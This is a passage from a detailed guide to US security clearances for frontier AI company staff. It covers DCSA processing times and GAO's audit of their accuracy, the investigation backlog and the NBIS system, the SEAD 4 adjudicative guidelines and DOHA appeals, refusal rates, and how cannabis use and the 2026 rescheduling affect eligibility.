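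The last 15 days, from 82 to 97, have two likely causes. Contractors' cases may be harder, and the two averages may describe different investigations. DCSA's charts for contractors normally cover clearances decided during a quarter, so someone who got a decision in May may have been investigated over the winter, when investigations took longer. High-risk investigations closed in the first three months of 2026 averaged 108 days.

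The council's statement that investigation is the longest phase was correct until recently, but it no longer holds for contractors. Jones's *What DCSA Actually Does*, a recruiting firm's guide, reports that high-risk cases across the government that closed in the summer of 2025 took 220 days, including 168 for investigation and 40 for adjudication.

Figures for contractors also differ from those for the government as a whole. The fairest comparison is the last quarter of 2025, when both used the fastest 90 percent:

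| | Contractors | Whole government |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | 227 days | 205 days |
| Secret | 156 days | 92 days |

The gap is much wider for Secret, probably because the government-wide pool includes so many military recruits, who are typically just out of school and have few past jobs, debts or foreign contacts to check. AI researchers in their thirties, with foreign co-authors and several past employers, give investigators much more to check. The contractor figures are a better guide for them, though even these may understate the wait.

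The Energy Department decides cases for nuclear evaluators who need a Q clearance. The fastest 90 percent of top-level cases for its contractors averaged under 200 days in every month of 2025. Those contractors received 1,323 top-level decisions that December, an unusually large number, compared with 679 in November.

The council sometimes changes a figure after publishing it. It first reported 104 days for a Secret clearance in the last quarter of 2025. Three months later, it reported 92 days for the same quarter without mentioning the change, as Jones notes in *DCSA Processing Times*. The next quarter's figure was 85 days, which is 19 days shorter than the original figure but only seven days shorter than the revised one.

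All of these times exceed the official targets. The older goal for a Top Secret clearance was 114 days from start to finish. The new targets are 75 days for high-risk cases and 40 for moderate-risk ones. Contractors now wait more than three times the new target for Top Secret and almost five times the target for Secret. The council's two documents give different targets for the investigation alone. The main report, counting all cases, gives 45 days for high-risk investigations and 15 for moderate-risk ones, while the supplement gives 60 and 20.

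### GAO's audit of the timeliness data

To check how far Congress could rely on such figures, GAO recalculated the averages from seven agencies' case records for spring 2024 and compared them with those ODNI was using. Of 42 timeliness statistics, 36 (86 percent) were inaccurate. A third of the 42 were wrong by at least 20 percent.

One mistake by DCSA caused 30 of the 36 errors. To calculate averages for the fastest 90 percent of cases, an agency should remove the 10 percent that took longest from start to finish, then use the remaining cases for every phase. DCSA instead removed the slowest 10 percent separately for each phase.

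For example, suppose eight of ten cases each take 20 days for initiation, 60 for investigation and 40 for adjudication. The ninth case differs only in its investigation, which takes 260 days, and the tenth only in its adjudication, which takes 140. The correct method excludes the ninth case because it took longest overall, and the average adjudication time for the remaining nine is 51 days. DCSA's method excludes the slowest case from each phase separately, so the ninth is left out of the investigation average and the tenth out of the adjudication average, which falls to 40 days. Every phase then looks normal, although two of the ten applicants had very slow cases.

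The mistake made agencies look faster than they were. ODNI calculated that the General Services Administration took 28 days for initiation when it took 36, and credited the Defense Department with meeting a goal for contractors that it had missed. DCSA used the faulty method from fiscal 2020 through fiscal 2024, which affected the figures for 95 percent of the clearances completed across the government. The council's public reports included the incorrect figures.

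DCSA accepted the finding and said it had corrected its method from October 2024. Part of any apparent slowdown in a phase around that date may therefore come from the change in method. Counting all cases, as the council now does, also removes this error because nobody has to choose which cases to drop.

GAO examined seven agencies that together report on over 90 percent of clearance holders, but it did not choose them at random. It also compared averages with case records but could not tell whether the records were right. Still, the problems it found go well beyond DCSA's mistake, since more than 60 percent of all the clearance data it examined, on timeliness and other subjects, was inaccurate or incomplete. GAO wrote in a later letter that ODNI had still not dealt with the problem. The recent averages are good enough to show that a contractor's Top Secret case takes most of a year, but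 a difference of a week or two between quarters means little.

### The backlog of investigations

The number of cases DCSA has open is the best available sign of whether waiting times will rise or fall. This inventory is always larger than the true backlog because it includes cases moving at a normal pace.

The inventory of pending cases peaked at about 725,000 in 2018, when the count was broader than it is today. The government launched Trusted Workforce 2.0 that year, and the reform's first phase focused on reducing this backlog, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025). The inventory later grew again, to 259,000 in the summer of 2024. It then fell in every quarter of fiscal 2025 and stood at 98,000 in January 2026.

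By the third quarter of fiscal 2026, the caseload had passed 152,000. The council gives two main reasons for the growth. Continuous vetting, the automated checks on people who already hold clearances, produced more alerts that needed an investigator. These cases rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, and that increase makes up about a third of the 54,000 added cases. The military and other agencies also sent in more requests, some for seasonal hiring and some to move existing posts to a higher level. Giancoli said demand for first-time investigations had been high since February, including from contractors.

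The council's main report puts the inventory for the same quarter at 121,000. This lower figure may leave out alert cases, since their number is close to the gap of 31,000, but the council does not explain the difference.

Average investigation times kept falling while the inventory of open cases grew, because the averages count only finished cases. The council warns that the extra cases could slow investigations in later quarters. A company that submits someone now may therefore wait longer than the 97-day average.

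During the government shutdown from October 1 to November 12, 2025, DCSA processed contractors' cases only if they supported "excepted" activities, meaning work that continues during a shutdown. For clearance requests submitted from noon on November 3, a government contracting office had to provide verification, according to DCSA's *NISP Notification*. The shutdown appears to have limited activity in the October to December quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY25-Q4 & FY26-Q1)*.

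The shutdown may also have made the backlog look better than it was. The inventory dropped from 162,000 to 109,000 cases in the quarter of the shutdown, the steepest fall of the period. DCSA pays for investigations from a fund it refills by charging the agencies it serves, so investigators could probably keep closing old cases while fewer new ones came in. If so, some of the surge that began in February was work the shutdown had delayed.

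### The delayed computer system

Many of the improvements that would shorten a case depend on the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), the computer system meant to support vetting from the first form to continuous checks. The Defense Department began building it in 2016, after hackers had stolen personnel vetting files and other sensitive data on more than 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. The department missed its 2019 completion date and several later ones, and in early 2024 DCSA paused the program to rethink it.

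DCSA now plans to modernize the old systems instead of replacing them outright. Spending on NBIS and the old systems totaled $2.4 billion through fiscal 2024, with another $2.2 billion to come by 2031, according to GAO testimony to a House subcommittee (Czyz, 2026, *Personnel Vetting*). DCSA aims to complete development by the end of fiscal 2027.

GAO considers the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. DCSA has not worked out the program's critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay pushes back the finish, and it has not calculated the risk of running late. NBIS officials answered that they build software in small steps and that a fixed critical path would misrepresent the work. That may be true of week-to-week programming, but the program's April 2025 action plan committed it to meeting GAO's scheduling standards. Between April 2025 and January 2026, officials postponed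 at least 46 percent of the NBIS milestones in the government's reform strategy.

The unfinished change that would probably help applicants most is wider use of automated approval for simple cases, which would give adjudicators more time for difficult ones. A service called eVetting already does this for some agencies, and 39 of a planned 68 used it in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. Other planned features would let agencies reuse fingerprints and stop asking people for forms the government already has. Complicated cases will still need human judgment, and DCSA's plan keeps people responsible for every decision. The council has moved its deadline for the whole reform from the end of fiscal 2026 to the end of fiscal 2028.

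## How adjudicators decide, and how a refusal is contested

Each of the thirteen guidelines in SEAD 4 deals with one part of a person's life.

| Guideline | What worries the government |
|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for espionage, terrorism, sabotage or the overthrow of the government |
| B. Foreign influence | People or property abroad that a foreign government could use to apply pressure |
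| C. Foreign preference | Acting for another country against US interests |
| D. Sexual behavior | Criminal or compulsive conduct, or conduct that invites blackmail |
| E. Personal conduct | Dishonesty, rule-breaking, refusal to cooperate with vetting |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts and taxes, or wealth with no known source |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drinking that impairs judgment |
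| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | Illegal drugs and misused medicines |
| I. Psychological conditions | Conditions that impair judgment or reliability |
| J. Criminal conduct | Offenses, with or without a prosecution |
| K. Handling protected information | Leaking or mishandling government or company secrets |
| L. Outside activities | Outside work that conflicts with security duties |
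| M. Use of information technology | Hacking and other misuse of computers |

Every guideline consists of a statement of the concern, a list of conditions that could disqualify someone, and a list of mitigating conditions. Suppose an engineer applies at 31 with a drunk-driving arrest from age 23. Under Guideline G, the arrest could disqualify the engineer even if no doctor ever diagnosed a drinking problem. Eight years without another incident is mitigating because it suggests the engineer is unlikely to do it again. The adjudicator has to decide whether the arrest or the eight years since matter more.

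To do so, they apply what SEAD 4 calls the whole-person concept. They consider all the reliable information about the applicant, favorable and unfavorable, and judge any troubling conduct by nine factors:

- how serious and extensive it was
- the circumstances, including whether the person knew what they were doing
- how often it happened and how recently
- the person's age and maturity at the time
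- how far they took part voluntarily
- whether they have reformed or otherwise changed for good
- their motive
- whether it exposes them to pressure or blackmail
- how likely it is to continue or happen again

The engineer does well on most of these, but a third arrest last year would reverse the result. SEAD 4 has no points system, so two careful adjudicators can disagree about a borderline case. A concern under a single guideline can be enough for a refusal, and so can several small problems that would each pass alone, if they form a pattern of poor judgment. Adjudicators must resolve doubt in favor of national security, so they have to refuse when they find the arguments evenly balanced.

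Instead of refusing, adjudicators can grant eligibility with a warning, or on conditions such as counseling, extra monitoring or regular financial statements. Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates* cites a 2024 DCSA fact sheet that limits conditional grants to five guidelines: sexual behavior, finances, alcohol, drugs and criminal conduct. If the applicant doesn't return the paperwork within 20 days, DCSA closes the case without a decision.

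The Bond Amendment, a 2008 law, bars agencies from granting a clearance at any level to a current unlawful drug user. For SCI, Restricted Data and special access programs (which have extra controls), it also excludes people who were sentenced to more than a year in prison and served at least a year, were dishonorably discharged from the military, or have been declared mentally incompetent by a court or agency. An agency can waive these last three bars in a deserving case, but not the one on drug users.

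### Whether SEAD 4 is still in force

The 2017 text still appears to be in force in December 2026. Many people expected a change after the government partially reclassified marijuana in spring 2026, but ClearanceJobs' *Marijuana Reclassification and Security Clearances* (2026) pointed out in April that this would take something like an executive order amending SEAD 4 to exclude marijuana use. In May, the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants* (2026) still treated changes to the guidelines as a future possibility. The latest dated confirmation is a July 27 decision in which DOHA judge Garcia (2026) applied the guidelines that took effect in June 2017.

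Part 147 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations is an outdated source for the adjudicative guidelines. Jones warns that its list dates from 1998 and has titles that the government dropped in 2017.

### Why candor matters so much

An adjudicator tries to predict whether someone will protect secrets, not to decide whether they committed an offense. Under Guideline J, a credible allegation or an admission can count against someone who was never charged. But an old crime may count for little if the applicant freely admits it and is unlikely to repeat it. Under the executive order on contractors' clearances, a refusal is not a finding of disloyalty. In *ISCR Case No. 25-01153*, a DOHA decision on a cannabis user, Harvey (2026) describes such rulings as extrapolations about potential risk, which can be made even if nobody has compromised anything.

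This prediction depends heavily on the applicant's own account, because investigators cannot check every year of a person's life. The government also relies on clearance holders to report their own mistakes. Lying on the form is strong evidence that an applicant would also hide a later mistake, such as losing a classified document.

Under Guideline E, refusing to cooperate with vetting or to answer truthfully "will normally result in an unfavorable" decision. Guideline E is also not among the five guidelines that allow a conditional grant, so an applicant may get eligibility on probation despite having debts, but not after lying about them.

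Deliberately leaving an old problem off the form also creates a new one. Suppose a researcher was fired at 22 for padding a timesheet. At 35, this is a minor matter from long ago. But if the form asks about it and the researcher deliberately omits it, the adjudicator now has to consider a recent lie to the government, told by a mature adult.

Falsification has to be deliberate, so an honest lapse of memory doesn't count. Even a deliberate omission can be mitigated if the applicant corrects it promptly, before anyone confronts them. It can also be mitigated if a lawyer or security officer advised them to leave the fact out and they cooperated fully once they learned they had to disclose it. A company's security staff should never give that advice. A knowingly false answer on a material matter can lead to up to five years in prison under Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code. OPM, the government's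 personnel office, warns in its instructions for the SF-86 that applicants can also lose their eligibility and their job.

The statistics are weaker evidence than the rule itself that concealment leads to refusal. Hakamaa, a former military policeman and background investigator, found that drug refusals among the cases DOHA published in 2025 usually involved people who had failed to disclose their use or who said they would continue. An often-quoted Pentagon letter from 2017 covers 165 contractor employees who received interim eligibility and later lost their cases, 151 of whom had hidden a problem. Jones notes that people misread this letter. Concealment explains how these employees got interim eligibility, but the final refusals rested mostly on the problems themselves, which were usually financial.

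### Hacking histories and leaked company secrets

Some good security engineers have entered a computer system without permission. Guideline M covers unauthorized entry, using one system to break into another, and altering or destroying data, even if no court was involved. A penetration test is authorized if the system's owner agreed to it, and engineers who run these tests should keep the written permission.

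Conduct can be mitigated if it happened long ago, if it was minor and meant to help an organization run better, or if it was accidental and promptly reported. A 28-year-old who got into a school server at 15 has a good case because they were young and years have passed, but one who tried out a new tool on a stranger's network last year does not.

Guideline K protects proprietary information as well as government secrets. An AI company employee may therefore have a problem under it for taking unreleased model results to a conference, copying source code to a personal laptop or pasting confidential files into an unapproved chatbot, even if none of the material was classified. Guideline E covers breaking a written promise to an employer. A researcher who broke a confidentiality agreement to publicize a safety concern could face questions under both guidelines. Neither lists public interest as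 a mitigating condition, so the researcher would have to rely on motive, one of the nine whole-person factors.

Guideline L may also surprise researchers. Even unpaid work for an organization that publishes on defense, foreign affairs or protected technology, as many think tanks do, can raise a concern. The usual remedy is to disclose the work and to stop doing it if the security office objects.

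Misuse of computers or information seems to decide few cases. The Pentagon's 2017 letter attributes 6 of that fiscal year's 114 contractor suspensions to misuse of computers and another 6 to misuse of information, and it lists neither among the grounds for refusal. But former hackers probably made up a smaller share of defense contractors' staff in 2017 than they do of a frontier AI company's security team now.

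### From statement of reasons to decision

DCSA can clear a contractor's employee, suspend their eligibility or issue a preliminary decision against them. Jones points out that a 2025 directive does not list outright refusal or revocation among DCSA's powers over contractors. If DCSA cannot decide in the applicant's favor, the case follows the procedure in the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), a directive that DOHA still applies.

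The applicant first receives a statement of reasons, which sets out the allegations in as much detail as national security permits. They have 20 days to get a sworn answer to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA). The answer must admit or deny each allegation separately, as a general denial is not enough. An applicant who wants a hearing must ask for it in the same answer. DOHA may extend the deadline for good cause, but if the applicant doesn't answer, it can close the case and refuse eligibility.

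If neither side asks for a hearing, a judge decides the case from the written record. The government's lawyer, called Department Counsel, sends the applicant the evidence, and the applicant has 30 days to reply in writing. This is less trouble than a hearing, but it is usually a poor choice for someone who needs to convince the judge that they have changed, because the judge never meets them and they cannot add evidence on appeal.

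At a hearing, the applicant may bring a lawyer or another representative, call witnesses and cross-examine the government's witnesses. The public may attend unless the applicant asks for a closed hearing or the judge has good reason to order one. The government can withhold a confidential informant's name or a classified record and provide a summary instead. If it does, only the Secretary of Defense or the head of another department or agency can make the final refusal, after personally reviewing the case.

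Department Counsel must prove only the facts that the applicant disputes. The standard is "substantial evidence", which Harvey, quoting a federal appeals court, defines as more than a scintilla but less than a preponderance. The government can therefore establish a fact without showing that it is more likely true than false. The applicant must then rebut, explain or mitigate the facts, and has the final burden of persuading the judge. Once a security concern exists, there is a strong legal presumption against granting a clearance. An applicant who admits every allegation therefore leaves the government nothing to prove and has to win on mitigation.

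Either side can appeal by filing a notice within 15 days of the decision and a written argument within 45. The Appeal Board reviews only whether reasonable evidence supports the judge's findings, whether the judge followed the required procedure, and whether the conclusions were arbitrary or contrary to law. It accepts no new evidence, so an applicant cannot rely on, for example, six more months of sobriety since the hearing. The board can uphold the decision, reverse it or send it back.

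Someone who loses must wait a year from the first unfavorable decision before reapplying. An employer has to sponsor them again, and the applicant must give DOHA's director evidence that they have dealt with the problem. If the director is not persuaded, the applicant must wait another year.

The case normally stops if the person no longer needs access, for example because their employer reassigns or dismisses them. It continues only if the hearing has begun, if there has been a decision, or if the government suspended the person's existing clearance and they ask in writing to go on. An AI company that moves an employee to other work when the statement of reasons arrives may therefore leave allegations unresolved that the employee will have to face at their next employer. A company that wants to retain the employee should keep them on work that needs a clearance at least until the hearing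 begins.

Applicants cannot use this procedure to challenge the loss of interim eligibility during the investigation, and decisions about sensitive compartmented information (SCI) follow the responsible agency's own rules. Someone who eventually wins can claim lost earnings only if the department's gross negligence caused the refusal or suspension, and cannot claim legal fees.

### How long a contested case takes

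Harvey decided the case of a 55-year-old chief executive of a defense contractor who had used cannabis to sleep and disclosed it on the form. The executive represented himself.

| Date | Step | Days since application |
|---|---|---|
| October 4, 2023 | He submits the form | 0 |
| February 28, 2025 | He answers DOHA's written questions | 513 |
| December 4, 2025 | DCSA issues the statement of reasons | 792 |
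| January 8, 2026 | He answers it and asks for a hearing | 827 |
| March 31, 2026 | Hearing by video | 909 |
| April 17, 2026 | The judge refuses eligibility | 926 |

The applicant waited more than two years after filling in the form before the formal dispute began. He was still using cannabis for much of that time, and stopped in September 2025. The dispute itself took only 134 days. The judge found him candid and credible but considered about six months of abstinence too short, adding that with more time he would be "an excellent candidate". He could reapply in April 2027 at the earliest, three and a half years after he first filled in the form.

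Other disputes last much longer after the statement of reasons. In a drug case, Garcia (2026) decided for the applicant on March 20, 2026, more than 17 months after the statement. The applicant whom Garcia refused in July had waited more than 21 months. A company that needs somebody to work on a particular hazard should start clearing a substitute as soon as a statement of reasons arrives, even if it expects the employee to win.

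### How often the government refuses

The government does not publish a current refusal rate. DCSA (2025) reported about 722,800 adjudications in fiscal 2025 but not how many were refusals, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has not released a report on clearance decisions since April 2020. The older figures differ because they cover different groups of people.

In fiscal 2021 the Defense Department's adjudication office closed 836,461 cases and recorded 1,810 denials and revocations, or 0.22 percent, according to Jones. The cases include checks for building passes and ordinary federal employment, so this rate understates the risk for a clearance applicant. Slides for cleared companies from DCSA (2021) list 2,529 denials and revocations for contractors' employees alone, against about 180,800 adjudications, or 1.4 percent. Contractors are only part of the department's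 caseload, so either the two counts use different definitions or at least one is wrong. Using a freedom of information request, ClearanceJobs (2021) found an average of about 5,657 denials and revocations a year across the Defense Department from fiscal 2016 to 2019.

Intelligence agencies have denied clearances at higher rates. In fiscal 2015, the last year with figures for named agencies, the CIA denied 8.5 percent of initial cases, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency 7.0 percent and the NSA 6.1 percent. The FBI and the State Department each denied 0.1 percent, but they reject some applicants earlier, in a suitability review, and do not count them as clearance denials.

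For an AI company going through DCSA, one or two formal refusals per hundred applicants is a reasonable guess. The estimate is uncertain partly because the figures mix new applicants with people who already held clearances, and partly because GAO found serious errors in the underlying records. For one quarter of 2024, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency reported 839 Top Secret decisions on contractors, but its own case files showed 142. The company will probably lose more people to withdrawals and delay than to refusals.

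Financial problems are the most common ground for refusal. Of the 486 contractor refusals in the Pentagon's 2017 letter, 378 involved finances, 102 personal conduct, 66 drugs, 63 criminal conduct and 33 foreign influence. Some involved more than one of these. The letter counts people who had received an interim decision between 2014 and 2016, and the count stops in mid-October. Still, financial issues also outnumbered all others combined in the 627 cases that DOHA published in 2025, according to Hakamaa.

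Many applicants worry more than they should that their mental health will count against them. Between 2012 and 2018, the Defense Department took about 2.36 million adjudicative actions and refused or revoked eligibility for psychological reasons alone in 12. Another 380 people were refused eligibility or had it revoked over a psychological concern combined with something else. SEAD 4 forbids adjudicators to count counseling alone against anyone.

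People who contest a refusal usually lose. ClearanceJobs' *Top Reasons for Security Clearance Denial in 2021* (2022) counted 462 initial cases at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals that year, of which applicants won 127, or 27 percent. Applicants who contest may not be typical of everyone who receives a statement of reasons, so this rate is weak evidence of the chances of someone still deciding whether to answer one.

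### Consistency and the courts

Critics complain that similar people get different decisions and that courts rarely correct wrong ones. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy had refused to clear a worker at a submarine base, and the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of that decision. The Court wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance" and that officials should err, if they must, on the side of denial. Federal courts have since mostly declined to review the merits either. They sometimes hear claims that an agency broke its own rules or violated the Constitution, but judges disagree about the limits of this review. SEAD 4 also says it is not intended to create a right to judicial review.

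The government wants courts to defer to its clearance decisions for several reasons. The President controls access to national security information as commander in chief. Adjudicators are predicting behavior, and a judge with no experience of espionage cases isn't obviously better at it. Airing some of the evidence in court would expose informants. Wrongly granting a clearance can also do more harm than wrongly refusing one, because it may compromise a weapon or an intelligence source rather than one person's career.

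These reasons are strongest when a case depends on classified intelligence. They are much weaker for an ordinary dispute over unpaid taxes or past cannabis use, where the evidence is unclassified and a DOHA judge has already heard it in public. Limited court review of such cases would endanger few secrets, though it would add delay to a process that already takes years.

The charge of inconsistency is harder to prove. The CIA's and FBI's refusal rates differ partly because the agencies count differently. Garcia granted one drug case in March and refused another in July, but the facts may simply have differed. Still, guidelines with no fixed waiting periods are bound to produce some uneven results, and outsiders cannot measure how many while the government withholds its refusal rates. It could publish those rates without revealing anything about individual applicants.

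Contractors' employees are better placed than many government staff because they get a hearing before the decision and a written explanation after it. GAO found in 2014 that military and civilian employees at the Defense Department could appear in person only on appeal, and that the Army and Air Force often explained their final decisions in a short memorandum. GAO asked the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to consider whether everyone should go through the same process. ODNI agreed, but the recommendation is still open twelve years later, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Review ODNI Agreed to in 2014 Is Still Not Done* (2026).

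## Cannabis and other drug use

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, where state law allows adults to buy cannabis. Federal law still prohibits recreational use everywhere, and adjudicators apply federal law. An engineer's cannabis use can therefore count against them even if it was legal in California and acceptable to their employer. Most people in this position can still get a clearance if they stop before they sign the application and truthfully report what they used.

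### What counts as misuse

Guideline H, the part of SEAD 4 on drugs, treats drug use as a concern because drugs can impair people and because taking them illegally raises doubt about whether a person follows rules. The second concern matters more in most cannabis cases.

The Security Executive Agent's definition of drug misuse covers illegal use of any controlled substance, meaning any drug on the five schedules of the Controlled Substances Act. It also covers misuse of prescription and over-the-counter medicines, and use of other substances that cause impairment or are taken for something other than their intended purpose. Under this definition, an engineer who takes a colleague's ADHD tablets or inhales nitrous oxide from a whipped-cream canister has misused a drug.

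Any drug misuse can disqualify an applicant, as can a positive test, a diagnosed substance use disorder or dropping out of prescribed treatment. Possession, which includes growing, buying and selling, is a separate ground, so a cannabis user often faces one allegation for using the drug and another for buying it. An applicant can also be disqualified for saying they intend to keep using drugs, or for failing to commit "clearly and convincingly" to stopping.

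Guideline H also has a separate condition for illegal drug use by people who have access to classified information or hold a sensitive position. A cleared employee has accepted the rule against drug use in exchange for the government's trust, so using cannabis anyway is better evidence of how they will treat other security rules than trying it at college, before they had made any promise to the government. The condition's wording may not cover an employee who has been found eligible for access but has never had it, but the general condition on substance misuse still applies.

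SEAD 4 lists four mitigating conditions:

- The use was so long ago, so infrequent or in such circumstances that it is unlikely to recur or casts no doubt on the person's judgment now.
- The person admits the problem, shows what they have done about it and has established a pattern of abstinence.
- The person misused prescription drugs after a severe or prolonged illness for which a doctor had prescribed them, and has stopped.
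- The person has completed a prescribed treatment program, including aftercare, without relapse and with a favorable prognosis from a qualified medical professional.

Most technology workers would rely on the first two mitigating conditions. SEAD 4 gives three examples of evidence for the second: cutting ties with drug-using associates, avoiding the places where the person used drugs, and signing a statement of intent to abstain from all drug misuse, which acknowledges that any future misuse is grounds for revoking eligibility. An applicant loses nothing by signing the statement and should offer it without waiting for a request, but a recent promise is weak evidence without some months of abstinence behind it.

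Cutting ties with people who use drugs is harder in San Francisco, where half a team may use cannabis at weekends. SEAD 4 does not require this, and judges can be sensible about it. Harvey credited the chief executive described in the previous section with avoiding drug users, even though his grandmother took cannabis for insomnia.

### The bar on current users and the questions on the form

The Bond Amendment bars agencies from granting or renewing a clearance for any "unlawful user of a controlled substance". Agencies cannot waive this bar, so mitigating factors cannot help a current user. The Security Executive Agent has extended the bar to people in sensitive positions. An applicant who falls under it can still go through the agency's usual review procedure and argue that they are no longer a user.

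SEAD 4 defines "addict" and "controlled substance" for this purpose but does not define "unlawful user" or set a number of days after which someone stops being one. Someone who used cannabis last weekend and plans to use it again is clearly a current user, and someone who stopped two years ago is not, but adjudicators have to judge the cases in between.

On the SF-86, applicants must report any illegal drug use, purchases or other involvement in the last seven years, and any illegal drug use while holding a clearance, however long ago. They must answer according to federal law, even where a state permits the drug. For each drug, they give dates and frequency and say whether they intend to use it again. Some people honestly answer that they do, which is itself a disqualifying condition. Applicants can avoid this by deciding to stop and then truthfully saying so. The form includes a promise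 that prosecutors will not use truthful answers in this section as evidence against the applicant in a criminal case.

### The 2021 guidance on cannabis

After states began to legalize cannabis, federal officials at first said their policy had not changed. The DOHA decision *ISCR Case No. 25-00950* (Driskill, 2026) summarizes a 2014 memorandum in which the Director of National Intelligence wrote that disregard for federal cannabis law remained relevant to clearances. The Office of Personnel Management sent agencies a similar reminder in 2015.

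In December 2021 the Director of National Intelligence issued softer guidance, under which past recreational cannabis use may be relevant to a decision "but not determinative". Adjudicators should consider how often the person used cannabis and whether they can show they are unlikely to use it again, for example by signing a statement. The guidance encourages agencies to tell prospective employees to stop using cannabis when vetting begins, which it defines as when they sign the SF-86.

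This guidance has had some effect at DOHA. According to Harvey, the Appeal Board requires judges to consider the differences between cannabis use that complies with state law and use of other illegal drugs. A judge who still finds that cannabis use casts doubt on a first-time applicant must explain why. In April 2025 the board went further and wrote that recreational cannabis use sometimes warrants little or no negative inference about a person's judgment.

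The guidance also covers CBD, a non-intoxicating cannabis compound sold in oils, drinks and sweets. Under the 2018 law that legalized hemp, products with more than 0.3 percent delta-9 THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis, still counted as marijuana, whatever the label said. The guidance warns that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not certify THC levels in these products, so someone who buys a mislabeled oil may fail a drug test. In November 2025 Congress adopted a much tighter definition of hemp, due to take effect a year later, which makes old advice about "legal" hemp products unreliable. Applicants do best to avoid these products.

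The rules on cannabis investments are the ones most likely to surprise well-paid AI staff. Knowingly investing directly in a cannabis grower or retailer, such as a friend's dispensary, can count against an applicant as a sign of poor judgment. If an applicant holds cannabis shares through a diversified mutual fund, such as an index fund, adjudicators should presume that the applicant did not choose them and disregard the holding.

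### Why rescheduling did not change clearance rules

In December 2025 President Trump directed the Attorney General to finish moving cannabis from Schedule I, the strictest category, to Schedule III. On April 23, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) made that change for FDA-approved drugs that contain marijuana, as well as for marijuana products regulated under a state medical license. Recreational cannabis stayed in Schedule I.

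The Justice Department left the rest to a hearing. It had begun one in 2024 but ended it and started again, explaining in its new notice that this would probably be faster. The new hearing opened on June 29 before Derek Julius, an administrative law judge at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and had to finish by July 15 (DEA, 2026).

In September GAO published a report calling for better policies on how agencies evaluate drugs for scheduling (Angell, *Federal Watchdog Agency Says Drug Scheduling Process Has 'Gaps'*, 2026). Three opponents of rescheduling who had testified in July asked for a pause, and Julius granted one (NORML, *Judge Temporarily Stays Marijuana Rescheduling Proceedings*, 2026). In October Julius refused to reopen the hearing for testimony on the report but allowed more briefs (NORML, *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing*, 2026). NORML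 campaigns for legalization and complains that DEA shut it and similar groups out of the hearing.

*DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reports that the parties had filed their final briefs by November 6 and that Julius had yet to make a recommendation. The recommendation will not be binding. The parties will have 20 days to object to it, and then the head of DEA will decide, according to the trade site Cannabis Legalization News. Lawsuits are likely to follow.

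The April order faces several challenges in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray (*Clearing the Haze*, 2026). In October, the government and the challengers were still agreeing on dates for their briefs (Angell, *Feds And Marijuana Opponents Agree On Briefing Schedule In Lawsuit*, 2026). Meanwhile, the DEA has begun giving federal approval to more than 900 medical dispensaries (Zimmermann, *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries*, 2026).

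Rescheduling has not changed the clearance rules. Arnold & Porter points out that Guideline H covers drugs on all five schedules, so a product moved from Schedule I to Schedule III remains covered. The firm concludes that clearance holders and applicants still may not use medical cannabis, even where their state allows it.

It is safest for clearance holders to assume that medical cannabis use can still endanger their clearance, though the drug's schedule alone does not quite prove this. Guideline H covers illegal use and misuse, and cleared people lawfully take other Schedule III drugs, such as testosterone, when a doctor prescribes them. It is less clear whether a state medical card makes cannabis use lawful under federal law in the way a prescription does. A patient who relies on a card while that is unsettled risks their job. Even full rescheduling would not help recreational users, because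 taking a Schedule III drug without a prescription is also illegal.

### Three decisions from 2025 and 2026

None of these cases clearly involves a technology worker, but the facts could easily belong to one.

Harvey decided the first case, the chief executive's, six days before the rescheduling order. The executive had a state medical card and took 10 or 20 milligrams of THC most nights. On his form he said he intended to continue but would stop if a clearance required it. He repeated the offer in his interview and in written answers. Nobody told him to stop, although the written questions he answered in February 2025 included a statement that cannabis was federally illegal. He continued for another seven months, hoping for an exception, and stopped because he and his wife were having fertility treatment. By the hearing he had a clean hair test and had signed a statement of intent.

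Harvey's decision states that the executive used cannabis after he received the statement of reasons. This appears to be a mistake, because by the decision's own dates he stopped on September 30 and DCSA issued the statement on December 4. The mistake probably did not decide the case, since the executive had used cannabis after applying.

The second applicant, a 55-year-old employee of a defense contractor, never tried to stop. He wrote on his form in November 2024 that he used cannabis "rarely", and told an investigator a month later that this meant two or three times a year. By July 2025 he was reporting monthly use and a history going back to 1985. He knew it was federally illegal and intended to continue. He asked for a decision on the written record, did not respond to the government's evidence, and was denied a clearance.

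Harvey also describes a 2025 appeal, *ISCR Case No. 24-01001*, by a man who had stopped using cannabis about a year before his hearing. He had used it for four months after submitting his form, while assuring the government more than once that he did not intend to use it. The Appeal Board upheld the revocation of his clearance. It wrote that his history of use mattered less than his continuing to use cannabis when he knew it was inconsistent with eligibility.

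| | Chief executive | Contractor employee | 2025 appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use after applying | Nearly two years, almost daily | At least eight months, monthly by the end | Four months |
| Time since last use | Six months at the hearing | None shown | About a year at the hearing |
| Promise | Offered to stop if told; later signed a statement | None; planned to continue | Said he would not use it, then did |
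| Outcome | Refused | Refused | Revoked |

The man who had abstained longest still lost his case because he had broken his word. All three kept using cannabis after signing the form, although under the 2021 guidance applicants should stop by then. The executive's excuse that nobody had told him to stop is understandable, but it did not persuade the judge. Before candidates open the form, a company's security officer should tell each of them in writing to stop using cannabis.

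These decisions make the odds look worse than they are, because adjudicators can approve former occasional cannabis users without sending their cases to a judge. Some applicants whose cases do reach a judge also win, as one did before Judge Garcia in March 2026.

### Whether a 365-day rule exists

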